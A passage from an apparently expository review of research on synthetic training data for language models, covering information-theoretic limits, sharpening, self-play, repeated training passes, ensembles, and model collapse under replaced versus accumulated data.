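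I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

Here I(X; Z) is the mutual information between X and Z, the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. The model depends only on the text and on chance, so someone who already has the text learns nothing more about X from the model. The text and model together therefore contain exactly as much information about X as the text alone. The model alone cannot contain more than the two together, so it cannot contain more than the text.

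Suppose an experiment has two equally likely outcomes, and the evidence in the training text points to the right one 70 per cent of the time. The text holds about 0.12 bits of the one bit needed to settle the question. If a model trained on that text wrote a million essays about the experiment, a second model trained on all of them would still have at most 0.12 bits. Running the experiment would supply the other 0.88 bits.

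Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues apply this reasoning to the double-slit experiment, arguing that no algorithm trained on earlier human knowledge could have predicted its result. They may overstate this slightly, since the same physical laws also shaped earlier observations. The old texts could therefore have contained faint clues, although rewriting the texts could not have strengthened them.

In a chain where each model trains only on the previous model's output, the information about X can stay the same or fall, but it cannot rise. Li and colleagues then add an outside signal S, such as a test result, which changes the limit for each round to

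I(X; next model) ≤ I(X; current model) + I(X; S | current model)

The last term is the information the signal provides about X beyond what the current model already contains. Random sampling adds nothing to this term. It produces varied attempts, but something else has to identify the good ones.

The limit applies to a group of models as a whole. A model trained on chemistry papers can learn new facts from one trained on medical records, but without outside information the group can't learn more than its combined training data contains.

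In ongoing work that Li and colleagues also describe, they trained a model to judge whether answers met users' requirements, such as being concise. In one version, the model had to infer the requirements itself, and each round of training used its earlier judgements. The answers stayed the same, but the model accepted fewer each round and eventually rejected nearly all of them. They give no figures for this.

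Some proponents of this view conclude from the data processing inequality that model collapse is the expected result of any training loop that receives no outside information. That conclusion is too strong, because a model can keep all its information without violating the inequality. The losses in model collapse come from finite samples and imperfect training. The inequality also limits only information, and a model can improve at a task without gaining any.

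### New facts and new deductions

Mutual information is defined for an ideal reader with unlimited computing power. Such a reader knows the factors of 8051, 83 and 97, as soon as it sees the number. Anyone else has to find them, for example by noticing that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7). The calculation adds no new fact, but a model that trains on the result can answer a question it may have failed before.

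*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes this objection in general terms. It proposes a different measure of information, epiplexity, for the structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Because such a learner misses much of what its data implies, transforming the data can make more of it learnable.

Synthetic data can also help simply by smoothing out some of the random variation in a small sample. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026), which studies series of measurements rather than text, finds that artificial series improve estimates even though they contain no new information about the system. The generator also introduces some bias, and the benefit levels off because more artificial samples cannot correct the generator's own errors.

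The information argument therefore limits new facts but not new deductions, and its importance varies by subject. The axioms of mathematics already determine which theorems follow from them, so models could in principle prove new theorems indefinitely without learning anything about the world. In most sciences, models could find overlooked implications of published results, but someone would still have to test many of them, because no text determines, for example, how a newly made drug affects patients.

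Strictly speaking, a proof checker may add no outside information, although Li and colleagues list proof checkers among the most successful outside signals. Its verdict follows from the proof and the rules of logic, and the training text may already contain those rules. The checker is useful because it computes the verdict reliably, whatever verdict the model would give.

Li and colleagues also count a judge model as an outside signal if it stays fixed while the learner changes. A frozen copy of the learner would meet this condition and might keep later models from drifting, but it could not supply facts beyond those in the original training text.

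### Sharpening

Training a model on its own output sometimes raises its test scores, even if it gives the model no new facts. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain such gains as "sharpening". Models are often better at judging answers than at writing them, so training can use a model's own judgement to concentrate its probability on answers it could already give.

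The simplest such judgement is the probability the model assigns to a complete answer. This is easy to calculate for any one answer, but the most probable answer can be very hard to find. Suppose a model begins its answer with "Yes" 60 per cent of the time and "No" 40 per cent of the time. After "Yes" it has ten equally likely ways to continue, so each complete answer has a probability of 6 per cent. After "No" it has only one, so that answer has a probability of 40 per cent. A model that always chooses the most probable next token starts with "Yes" and so never gives the most probable complete answer. If it instead samples several complete answers and trains on the most probable one, it can learn to give that answer directly.

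Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. When the reward is the logarithm of the answer's original probability p, the ideal result is a new probability proportional to

p^(1 + 1/β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose a model gives one of two answers with probability 60 per cent and the other with 40 per cent. With β = 1, these become about 69 and 31 per cent. With β = 0.1, they become about 99 and 1. Accuracy rises to 99 per cent if the model's favourite answer was right, but falls from 40 per cent to 1 if it was wrong.

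Huang and colleagues tested sharpening on small models that are now old. For each problem, they sampled 50 answers and trained the model on the most probable one. Compared with always choosing the most probable next token, this raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi3.5-Mini by 19 per cent on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but by only 2 per cent on a set of elementary school problems. These gains are relative, not in percentage points, and probably overstate the typical benefit, because the researchers chose combinations of model and task that had looked promising and reported the best point in each training run.

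The method also requires the model to produce a good answer occasionally. If an answer has a probability of one in a million, the model needs about a million attempts on average to produce it. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples and scores a model's answers has this limit. Deliberate exploration can avoid it, but only under further assumptions. In their tests, at least one of the 50 answers was almost always right, although some tasks were yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, where guessing would often succeed.

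*Data Curation Through the Lens of Spectral Dynamics* (2025) similarly argues that training a model on its own output can refine and recombine its existing features but cannot add new ones. The proof assumes that training can only use the features the model starts with, which is a strong assumption because neural networks can form new features as they train.

More recent work tests reinforcement learning in which the model supplies its own reward, for example by treating its most frequent answer as correct. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds that such training strengthens the model's initial preferences. It tends to succeed early and collapse later, though using a small dataset prevents the collapse. In *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026), several such rewards improved most of the models, but Llama3.1-8B, the weakest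 at reasoning, collapsed immediately under all of them. The researchers stopped the successful runs when accuracy on a separate set of problems peaked, so they still used known answers to decide when to end training.

But sharpening may not explain every gain. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports that training on a wrong majority answer can improve reasoning, and *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites research in which even random rewards helped some models.

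### Why self-play is harder outside games

Noam Brown explained to Latent Space why he doubts that self-play would work as well for language models as it did for Go programs.

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. Such games have a minimax strategy, which no opponent can beat on average. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. Brown said that self-play in these games is guaranteed to converge to a minimax strategy. Developers clearly want such a strategy in chess and Go.

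Even in two-player poker, the goal is less obvious. A minimax player won't lose to anyone in the long run, but it wins less from a weak opponent than an expert does. When the opponent folds too easily, the expert notices and bluffs more often. In Diplomacy, where seven players negotiate and form alliances, Brown first tried the approach that had worked in poker. It failed because the program had to understand the other players and adapt to them.

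Mathematics has no opponent to beat, but developers could create a contest by rewarding one model for setting problems that another cannot solve. The problem-setter could then win by asking for the product of two 30-digit numbers. This is very difficult for a language model, but as Brown pointed out, getting better at it isn't really the progress anyone wants. A calculator can already check the answer, so a verifier alone would not help. The system also needs a way to decide which problems are worth solving. In conversation, there is also no rule that determines who won. When the interviewer asked what the new objective should be, Brown said only that many people were thinking about it.

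His objection leaves room for useful self-play in language models, but without the guarantee that makes Go such an encouraging example. It also means that people or the outside world may have to supply the goal as well as the answers.

### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. David Silver led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning. They argue that imitating people cannot produce superhuman ability in many important subjects. They also expect strong systems to quickly outgrow any fixed method of producing synthetic data, so they think the data must improve along with the learner.

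Silver and Sutton want systems that keep learning over months or years and act in the world, for example by running programs or operating laboratory equipment. Their main concern is the source of the reward. When an expert judges a proposal before anyone tries it, the system can't learn to prefer good ideas that the expert underrates. They want grounded rewards, which come from what happens after the proposal is tried. A person who has eaten a cake can report whether it tasted good, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe. A health assistant could learn from a user's sleep and resting heart rate.

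Such measurements can also mislead, since a lower heart rate does not always mean better health. Silver and Sutton suggest that users' feedback could adjust which measurements count towards the reward. They believe a small amount of human data could then guide a great deal of independent learning, but they present no experiment that tests this.

Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more by working with a formal proving system. This shows how far a learner can go beyond its human examples with a reliable verifier. But proofs are deductions, so AlphaProof is weaker evidence that systems can learn new facts by acting in the physical world. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning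 did not extend from simulations with clear rewards to open-ended real problems. They expect the broad abilities of language models to help overcome this limitation.

Silver and Sutton also consider it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best available medium for thought, and they expect systems to find more efficient ways to reason. A system trained to copy human reasoning inherits its mistakes. One trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, an idea people abandoned only by testing it against the world. Without such testing, Silver and Sutton write, an agent will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

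One remedy they suggest is a world model, which an agent uses to predict the consequences of its actions and corrects as it observes what happens. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has also long promoted world models. When his interviewer mentioned this, Brown replied that language models already develop a world model implicitly, and that it improves as they grow. Even if Brown is right, a world model learned only from text has the same limit on new facts.

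Learning from the physical world is also slow. Silver and Sutton point out that drug trials cannot be completed overnight, even if AI designs the drug, and suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI self-improvement. Brown likewise said that waiting for results could be a bottleneck in drug discovery, and that a perfect simulator of human biology, which does not yet exist, could help.

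## How much more can be learned from a fixed body of text

A fixed body of text contains a fixed number of facts, but no model learns everything it could from its training text. The first dispute is therefore over how much developers leave unused, and whether a finite corpus limits improvement soon or only in principle. The simplest way to get more out of a text is to train on it again.

### The value of another pass

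The best-known estimate dates from 2023. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 10 million to 8.7 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes. They expressed the value of repeated text as the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect:

D′ = U + U·R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15.4. D′ replaces D in the 2022 scaling law. The first repeat is worth nearly as much as fresh text, and each later repeat is worth about 6 per cent less than the one before.

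Suppose a developer has one trillion tokens. Four passes (R = 3) are worth about 3.7 trillion fresh tokens, so the repeated text is almost as useful as new text. Forty passes process 40 trillion tokens but are worth only about 15 trillion fresh ones. As R grows, the exponential term approaches zero, so no number of passes is worth more than about 16.4 trillion. Having 16.4 times as much text would cut the part of the loss that comes from limited text by 54 to 64 per cent, depending on which of the two published exponents is right. By this formula, a finite corpus allows only finite improvement, but the limit is far beyond what one pass achieves.

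The evidence for a few passes is good. The 8.7-billion-parameter model, trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens, ended with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion. The formula is too optimistic about many passes. Some models began to get worse partway through training, for example in runs of 44 passes, which the formula can't represent because D′ never falls.

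### When repetition does harm

A model that reads the same text too often overfits, which means that it memorizes accidental details and predicts other text less well. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured this in models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 passes on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens. They count repeated tokens as fresh but add a penalty to the loss. Its simplest form is

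P·R·N/U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. Doubling the size of the model doubles the penalty, as does halving the text. In the most accurate version, each further pass does more damage than the last.

This changes the advice to developers. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues recommended spending extra computation on more passes over the text rather than on larger models. Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer passes beyond a certain budget. They attribute the disagreement to constants that Muennighoff and colleagues took from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs instead of fitting their own. They tested both recommendations on 500 million tokens with equal computation. The 2023 formula's choice of 950 million parameters and seven passes gave a perplexity of 19.3, while their own choice of 2.2 billion parameters and three passes gave 17.7.

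Developers can also reduce the penalty itself with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so that a parameter stays large only if training on the text keeps reinforcing it. The usual strength is 0.1. Lovelace and colleagues found that a strength of 1.0 cut P by about 70 per cent. It also raised the loss of models that read their text only once, which is partly why developers with plenty of text had little reason to use so high a strength.

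### Ensembles

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how well a model could do with little text and unlimited computation, using 200 million tokens of web text and models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. With ordinary weight decay and the best number of passes over the text, the lowest loss was about 3.75, and the largest model did worse than one less than half its size. When they tuned the weight decay for each size, using up to about 30 times the usual strength, the loss kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated 3.43 for a model of unlimited size.

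Ensembles, which are groups of models trained separately on the same text and whose predictions are averaged, did better still. The members differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of their training text. One explanation is that each member happens to learn different regularities, while a single model tends to learn only one set. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The estimated loss for an unlimited number of models, each of unlimited size, was 3.17.

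The ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that figure. The researchers emphasize this gain, but it rests on two extrapolations, first to an ensemble with infinitely many members and then to infinitely large members. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as the ordinary method would with 3.75 times as much text. They repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the extrapolated gain stayed above fivefold.

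An ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member has to run. Kim, Kotha and colleagues therefore had eight 300-million-parameter models write text together, and trained a single model of that size on a mix of this text and the original text. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of the same size. Even one 300-million-parameter teacher could improve a new model of its own size. The teacher's text helps the student learn more from the original, although it adds no facts.

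The gains also appeared in test scores. In one experiment, the researchers continued training Llama 3.2 3B on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens answered 40.6 per cent of questions correctly on average, against 39.2 per cent for one model trained on all 73 billion. The researchers call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, which is probably an overestimate. The larger run used another group's original settings and might have scored higher with different ones. Changing just one of those settings, the number of examples per update, raised the score of a model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent.

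Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports an even larger gain in pretraining. The company claims that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, matched an ordinary model trained on 1 billion tokens. That would be a tenfold gain in data efficiency, though the company is reporting on its own project.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, Q Labs, October 2026) reports a more detailed test, also with 100 million tokens. With a single model and fixed training settings, the loss reached 3.35 at 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, then rose with further computation. Adjusting weight decay and the size of the training steps to the scale of the run lowered the loss, but it still rose eventually. When ensembles were added, the loss kept falling and was below 3.20 at 10²⁰ operations, the largest amount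 tested.

### Diffusion models

Another proposal is to vary the training exercise on each pass through the text. Most diffusion language models learn to fill in tokens hidden at random, whereas ordinary models learn to predict the next token. Each pass hides different tokens, so the same sentence provides a new exercise. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), by Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, reported that diffusion models make better use of repeated text and overtake ordinary ones given enough computation.

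*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of diffusion models' advantage over ordinary models to the random hiding of tokens rather than to diffusion itself. It reports that ordinary models can match this advantage when trained with weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, using 100 million tokens and three model sizes. With 257 million parameters and the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a clearly lower loss than the ordinary model, 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for the ordinary model. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so the two may be equal. The results at 140 million and 664 million parameters were also close.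 Most of the reported advantage therefore came from training the ordinary model with too little weight decay.

Hiding tokens still helped a little when added to strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on both the normal text and a copy with some tokens hidden. This lowered the loss by about 0.006 at 72 million parameters and 0.03 at 1.4 billion, so the benefit grew with model size. They estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text.

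### Whether the gains last at larger scale

Nearly all these experiments used far less text and much smaller models than the leading developers do. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) studied how the value of repeating text changes with scale. The table shows the range each group covered in its main runs.

| Work | Largest single model (parameters) | Distinct text (tokens) |
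|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 8.7 billion | 100 million to 178 billion |
| Kim, Kotha and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 200 million to 1.6 billion |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 1 billion | 50 million to 6 billion |
| Xu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 100 million to 400 million |
| Qin and colleagues | 600 million | 30 million to 30 billion |
| Baron and colleagues | 398 million | 25 million to 400 million |

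Qin and colleagues keep the 2023 formula but let R* vary with the size of the model and the amount of text per parameter. This fits their results much better than a constant. With 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted values give an R* of about 14 for a model with 30 million parameters, close to the old constant, but only about 4 for one with 600 million. For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives about 0.6. Repeating the text without limit would then be worth only as much as having 1.6 times as much fresh text. They found that R* declines even more steeply for text that another model had paraphrased.

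The figure for 70 billion parameters comes from extending the formula to a model more than a hundred times larger than any trained in that study. An older result suggests that the figure is too pessimistic. For Muennighoff and colleagues' largest model, the formula predicts that four passes over 44 billion tokens are equivalent to about 119 billion fresh tokens. Under the scaling law of 2022, that would make the loss more than 1 per cent higher than with 178 billion fresh tokens, but the measured difference was 0.5 per cent.

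Kim, Kotha and colleagues are more optimistic. As text is added, their curves for the ordinary method and for ensembles fall at nearly the same rate, which would make the gain from ensembles roughly constant at any scale. Qin and colleagues trained only single models, so their results don't directly contradict this. But the prediction holds only if computation grows as fast as the ensembles require.

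By Baron and colleagues' rule of thumb, training two or more models becomes the best use of a computing budget above about 14,000 × U^1.9 operations, where U is the number of tokens in the collection. That is 2 × 10¹⁹ operations for 100 million tokens. For DeepSeek's 33 trillion, it would be about 7 × 10²⁹, more than ten times the scale that Epoch AI expected the largest training runs to reach in 2028. The second figure is very rough, because the rule comes from experiments with at most 400 million tokens. Still, it suggests that developers with the largest collections don't yet have enough computation for these methods, though developers working with small collections, such as text in a minority language, may already have enough.

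A constant gain would also only postpone a shortage. At the earlier growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, a fivefold gain would last less than two years.

### Comparison with people

People learn language from far less text than models do. Someone who heard speech at 150 words a minute for 16 hours every day would hear about a billion words in 20 years, or roughly 1.3 billion tokens, which is much more than real people hear and read. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on about 25,000 times that 1.3 billion.

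The data-limited experiments used amounts of text closer to what a person encounters, and the resulting models are still very weak. Xu and colleagues trained two 1.4-billion-parameter models on 100 million tokens, and the models scored 45 and 55 per cent on yes-or-no questions about a passage, where guessing gives about 50. An adult who has heard or read perhaps ten times as much language finds most such questions easy. So there is a much more efficient way of learning than any of these methods, at least for understanding ordinary language.

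The comparison is loose, however, because text is only part of what people learn from. They also see and handle the things that words refer to, choose what to pay attention to, ask questions and get corrected. Evolution has also shaped the brain, and nobody knows how many tokens of text would have the same effect. Perhaps no method could learn as much from the same words alone.

People and models also learn different things. A large model can answer questions about thousands of subjects that most people have never studied, and even the most efficient learner cannot recall a fact they have never come across. The human example is therefore evidence that models could learn to reason from less text, but weaker evidence that they could gain the same breadth of knowledge from it.

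### An experiment that would decide the point

A large developer could settle much of this by training a 70-billion-parameter model for eight passes over 100 billion tokens, with carefully tuned weight decay. It would then train the same model from scratch in separate runs, each a single pass over 100, 200, 400 or 800 billion fresh tokens from the same source, tuned with equal care. The results would show roughly how many fresh tokens give the same loss on held-out human text as the eight passes. The 2023 formula predicts about 660 billion, and Qin and colleagues' formula about 270 billion.

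The developer would also train four more copies on the repeated text, combine all five into an ensemble and distil it into a single model. All nine pretraining runs would take about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over a third of what Meta needed to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, though tuning and distillation would add to this. Repeating the experiment with a trillion tokens, and with computation increased to match, would show how the advantage changes with scale. If the distilled model still matched an ordinary model trained on several times as much text, a finite corpus would leave room for a great deal of further improvement. If the advantage had almost disappeared, developers would need new text or a different way of learning.

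## Whether keeping human text in the mix prevents degradation

Most experiments that found model collapse replaced the training data at each generation, whereas developers can keep their old text and add to it. One group of researchers has proved, for a simple kind of model, that retaining old data keeps the damage small. Another has proved, also for a simple model, that even a little machine-written data can stop larger datasets from helping. The two results are compatible because a model can avoid serious damage without continuing to improve.

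### Replace and accumulate

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to train a series of models using earlier models' output. In the "replace" case, each new model trains only on the output of the model before it. In the "accumulate" case, each new model trains on the original data and the output of every earlier model.

The proof concerns linear regression, which finds the weights that best relate inputs to a measured output. Because the measurements contain random noise, the first model's weights, w₁, differ from the true weights, w*, by a random error e₁. The first model then produces new outputs for the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same size, and the next model learns from these outputs.

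If data are replaced, the second model misses w₁ by a new error e₂, the third misses w₂ by e₃, and so on:

w_n = w* + e₁ + e₂ + … + e_n

Each generation adds an independent error of the same average size, so the expected squared error after n generations is n times that after the first.

If data accumulate, the nth model learns from n batches of equal size. A fit to the first n − 1 batches gives w_(n−1), the previous model. A fit to the newest batch alone would give w_(n−1) + e_n, because the previous model produced that batch. All the batches use the same inputs, so the fit to everything is the average of the fits to the separate batches, and the newest one counts for 1/n:

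w_n = [(n − 1)·w_(n−1) + w_(n−1) + e_n]/n = w_(n−1) + e_n/n

The total error is therefore e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + … + e_n/n, and its expected square is the first generation's multiplied by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error has grown by a factor of 10 if data are replaced and about 1.55 if they accumulate. After a hundred generations, the factors are 100 and 1.63.

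The accumulating chain also has more data, which accounts for much of the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third case, in which each generation's data come entirely from the newest model but the amount grows as fast as it would if data accumulated. The factor is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 2.9 after ten generations and 7.5 after a thousand. It grows slowly but without limit. The factor stays bounded only when the old data are kept, even though the original data make up just a tenth of the total by the tenth generation and a hundredth by the hundredth.

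### Experiments on children's stories

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories with about 470 million tokens. Each model generated a new collection of the same size, and they trained the next model either on that collection alone or on the original stories and all the generated collections so far. The table gives the loss on held-out stories from the original collection.

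| Model (parameters) | First generation | Fourth, accumulate | Fourth, replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (9 million) | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2 (12 million) | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2 (42 million) | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2 (126 million) | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

With replaced data, the smallest model's loss had reached 2.91 by the tenth generation, and the largest model was producing phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant" by the eighth. The researchers also gave the smallest model as much text as in the accumulating chain, but took all of it from the newest model. Its loss in the fourth generation was 2.18, between the results for replaced and accumulated data.

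The loss even fell slightly with accumulated data, but this is weak evidence that the models learned anything from the added stories. By the fourth generation, the models were training on four times as much text, and more training usually helps a model that has made only one pass over its data. Another of the group's tests suggests that repeating the original stories would have helped more. With a fifth of the original stories, the smallest model had a loss of 2.56 after one pass. Accumulating three batches of machine-written stories lowered this to 2.28, while three passes over the original stories alone lowered it to 1.99.

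GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so these were not human text either. The experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, whoever wrote it. Its simple stories also contain little of the rare content that models would lose first, according to theories of collapse.

Some of that loss did appear in an image generator that the group trained on photographs of faces. Its error rose across generations even with accumulated data, though much more slowly than with replaced data, and its faces rarely had glasses any more. Alemohammad and colleagues had concluded from an earlier experiment with faces that keeping a fixed set of real images only delays degradation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that the error was levelling off. It is hard to tell from a few generations which conclusion is right.

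### A fixed amount of training

When data accumulate, each generation takes more computation to train than the last, which developers may not be able to afford. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore tested a third arrangement, in which data accumulate but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. Their five tasks included pretraining on TinyStories and fine-tuning a language model to follow instructions. The error was higher than when models trained on all the accumulated data but lower than when new data replaced the old, and in most cases it levelled off.

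They also returned to the bell curve fitted repeatedly to 100 numbers. If the numbers are replaced, the estimated mean wanders. After 100 generations its expected squared error equals the whole variance of the original data. If the numbers accumulate, Kazdan and colleagues prove that the average estimated variance settles at

σ₀²·sin(x)/x, where x = π/√n

Here σ₀² is the original variance and n is the number of new samples per generation. For n = 100, this is 98.4 per cent of the original variance. The mean's expected squared error never exceeds the remaining 1.6 per cent, again about 1.64 times the first generation's error.

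Kazdan and colleagues tested whether the number of human examples matters more than their share by fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, on various mixtures of human and machine-written examples. Both the number and the share had an effect. When the model had 1,024 human examples or fewer, adding about 1,024 machine-written ones lowered the loss on human text. When it had more, additional machine-written examples almost always raised the loss. They suggest that removing poor machine-written data can help more than collecting additional good data. Their models wrote without human source documents, and the only filter removed long answers, so the result applies less clearly to text that developers have rewritten from human sources or checked.

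*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple statistical model of language to show that training only on synthetic data always leads to collapse. In this model, keeping the original data prevents collapse only if the amount of synthetic data is also limited.

### A fault in the random numbers

Some of the fastest collapses may result from a mistake in how researchers generate text. Language models choose tokens using random numbers, which a computer calculates from a starting value called a seed. The same seed always gives the same numbers, so researchers often fix it to make their work reproducible.

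Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, studied what happens when a whole batch of texts is generated with one seed and the next generation reuses it. They used vLLM, a popular program for running language models. At each step, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary, divides the token's probability by that number and picks the token with the largest result. It can therefore pick a token with a very small random number in many different contexts. If all the texts in a batch share a seed, vLLM picks the same tokens at the same positions in unrelated texts. Training makes those tokens more probable, and in the next generation the same random numbers favour them again.

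In each generation of their experiments, a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on 2,100 of the results. They measured variety as the share of four-word sequences that were distinct. For StableLM-2-1.6B, this share fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations when every text in every generation used the same seed. It was still 0.95 with a new shared seed for each generation, and it stayed above 0.99 with a separate seed for each text. Seven models fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 with the repeated seed, and all seven stayed at or above 0.98 with separate seeds.

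The damage was partly permanent. After three generations with the repeated seed, one phrase appeared in every text StableLM generated. When Liu and Han gave each text its own seed, the same model still produced the phrase in 46 per cent of its texts.

Liu and Han found this pattern in the program that Kazdan and colleagues used to generate text, which sent the model 64 identical empty prompts at a time with a single seed. In one generation of the data released for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, three quarters of the entries were texts that appeared 54 to 60 times each. Liu and Han do not claim to know how much the repetition affected the results. It makes the Gemma experiments less reliable as a guide to how fast language models degrade, but doesn't affect the mathematical results. It is also unlikely to explain the collapse that Shumailov and colleagues reported, because they used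 beam search, which does not draw tokens at random.

Degradation continued without the repeated seed. Five of the eight models drifted slowly. After three generations, the perplexity of their text, measured by another model, had risen by a third in the least affected model and about doubled in the most affected. The other three became incoherent. One of them, Granite-3.3-2B, produced long runs of symbols in 93 per cent of its texts, but still scored well on variety because no two were alike. All these chains replaced their data, so they do not test accumulation. They also used small models, and most ran only once.

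*Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, by Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues, introduces collapsebench, a framework intended to make such experiments easier to compare. It runs the whole cycle of selecting data, training a model and generating new text, with the main choices set in a single configuration. The team used it to study continual pretraining, in which developers train an existing model further on general text. When much of that text was synthetic, accuracy fell consistently over the generations, and realistic selection of the synthetic text reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. This result is more relevant to developers who keep adding to an existing model than results from a chain of fine-tuned models, because continual pretraining is closer to what they do.

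### Why a small share can stop progress

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues proved that enlarging the training set can fail to improve a model even when only 1 per cent of the data is synthetic. Their proof also concerns regression, but they examine how the error changes as the dataset grows while the share of synthetic data stays fixed.

A simpler problem shows how so little data can matter. Suppose we estimate an average from N numbers. A share s of them comes from a machine whose numbers are too high by b on average. The expected squared error is approximately

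v/N + s²b²

where v is the variance of a single number. The first term shrinks as we collect more data, but the second doesn't. If v and b are both 1 and s is 1 per cent, the second term is 0.0001. The first term falls to the same size at 10,000 numbers, so beyond that point a larger dataset hardly helps. With human numbers alone, the error would keep falling.

In the setting of Gerstgrasser and colleagues' proof, ten batches of accumulated data, nine of them machine-written, leave the error 1.55 times as large as a single human batch does. Ten human batches would have cut it to about a tenth of the single-batch error. Accumulation stops the error from growing without limit, but the additional machine-written data bring no improvement in this setting. The result is reassuring for someone who worries that future models will become useless, but it doesn't support the hope that machine-written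 text can replace the missing human text.

The simple formula treats b as fixed, as if the machine never improved. If the machine learned from the same growing collection of human data, b would shrink as the collection grew, and the second term would shrink with it until the problem disappeared. Developers can also reduce the share s as they collect more human data, or discard outputs that a check shows to be wrong. But an error that comes from how developers generate text, such as excluding unlikely words, would remain however much the machine learned.

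Dohmatob and colleagues found that larger models can make degradation worse. They also found that beyond a certain size, which can be extremely large for large datasets, larger models may reduce degradation but do not eliminate it.

Their evidence from language models is limited. According to Kang and colleagues, it comes from a 124-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Kang and colleagues regard their own larger experiments with rephrased pages as evidence that synthetic text need not harm a model. In the simple formula, b may be small for rephrased text because it stays close to its human source.

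### Several definitions of collapse

Researchers also disagree because they use "collapse" to mean different things. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, argue that the literature contains several definitions and that researchers sometimes switch between them within a single paper. *Context Collapse* (2026) credits them with finding at least eight. Schaeffer also helped lead both accumulation studies, so he has a position in the dispute, but the claim about definitions is easy to check.

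Their main example is the work of Shumailov and colleagues, who define early collapse as the loss of rare content and late collapse as output that barely resembles the original. But Shumailov and colleagues also prove that the expected distance between the fitted bell curve and the original grows without limit. This result fits neither definition, because the distance can grow when the mean drifts, even if no rare content is lost.

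Whether a chain of models has collapsed can depend on the definition of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a chain as collapsed only if its error grows without limit, so a chain that accumulates data and has 1.64 times the original error has not collapsed. Dohmatob and colleagues also use the word when enlarging a dataset stops improving the model, and by that standard the same chain has collapsed. The image generator that stopped drawing glasses avoided unlimited error growth but showed early signs of losing rare content.

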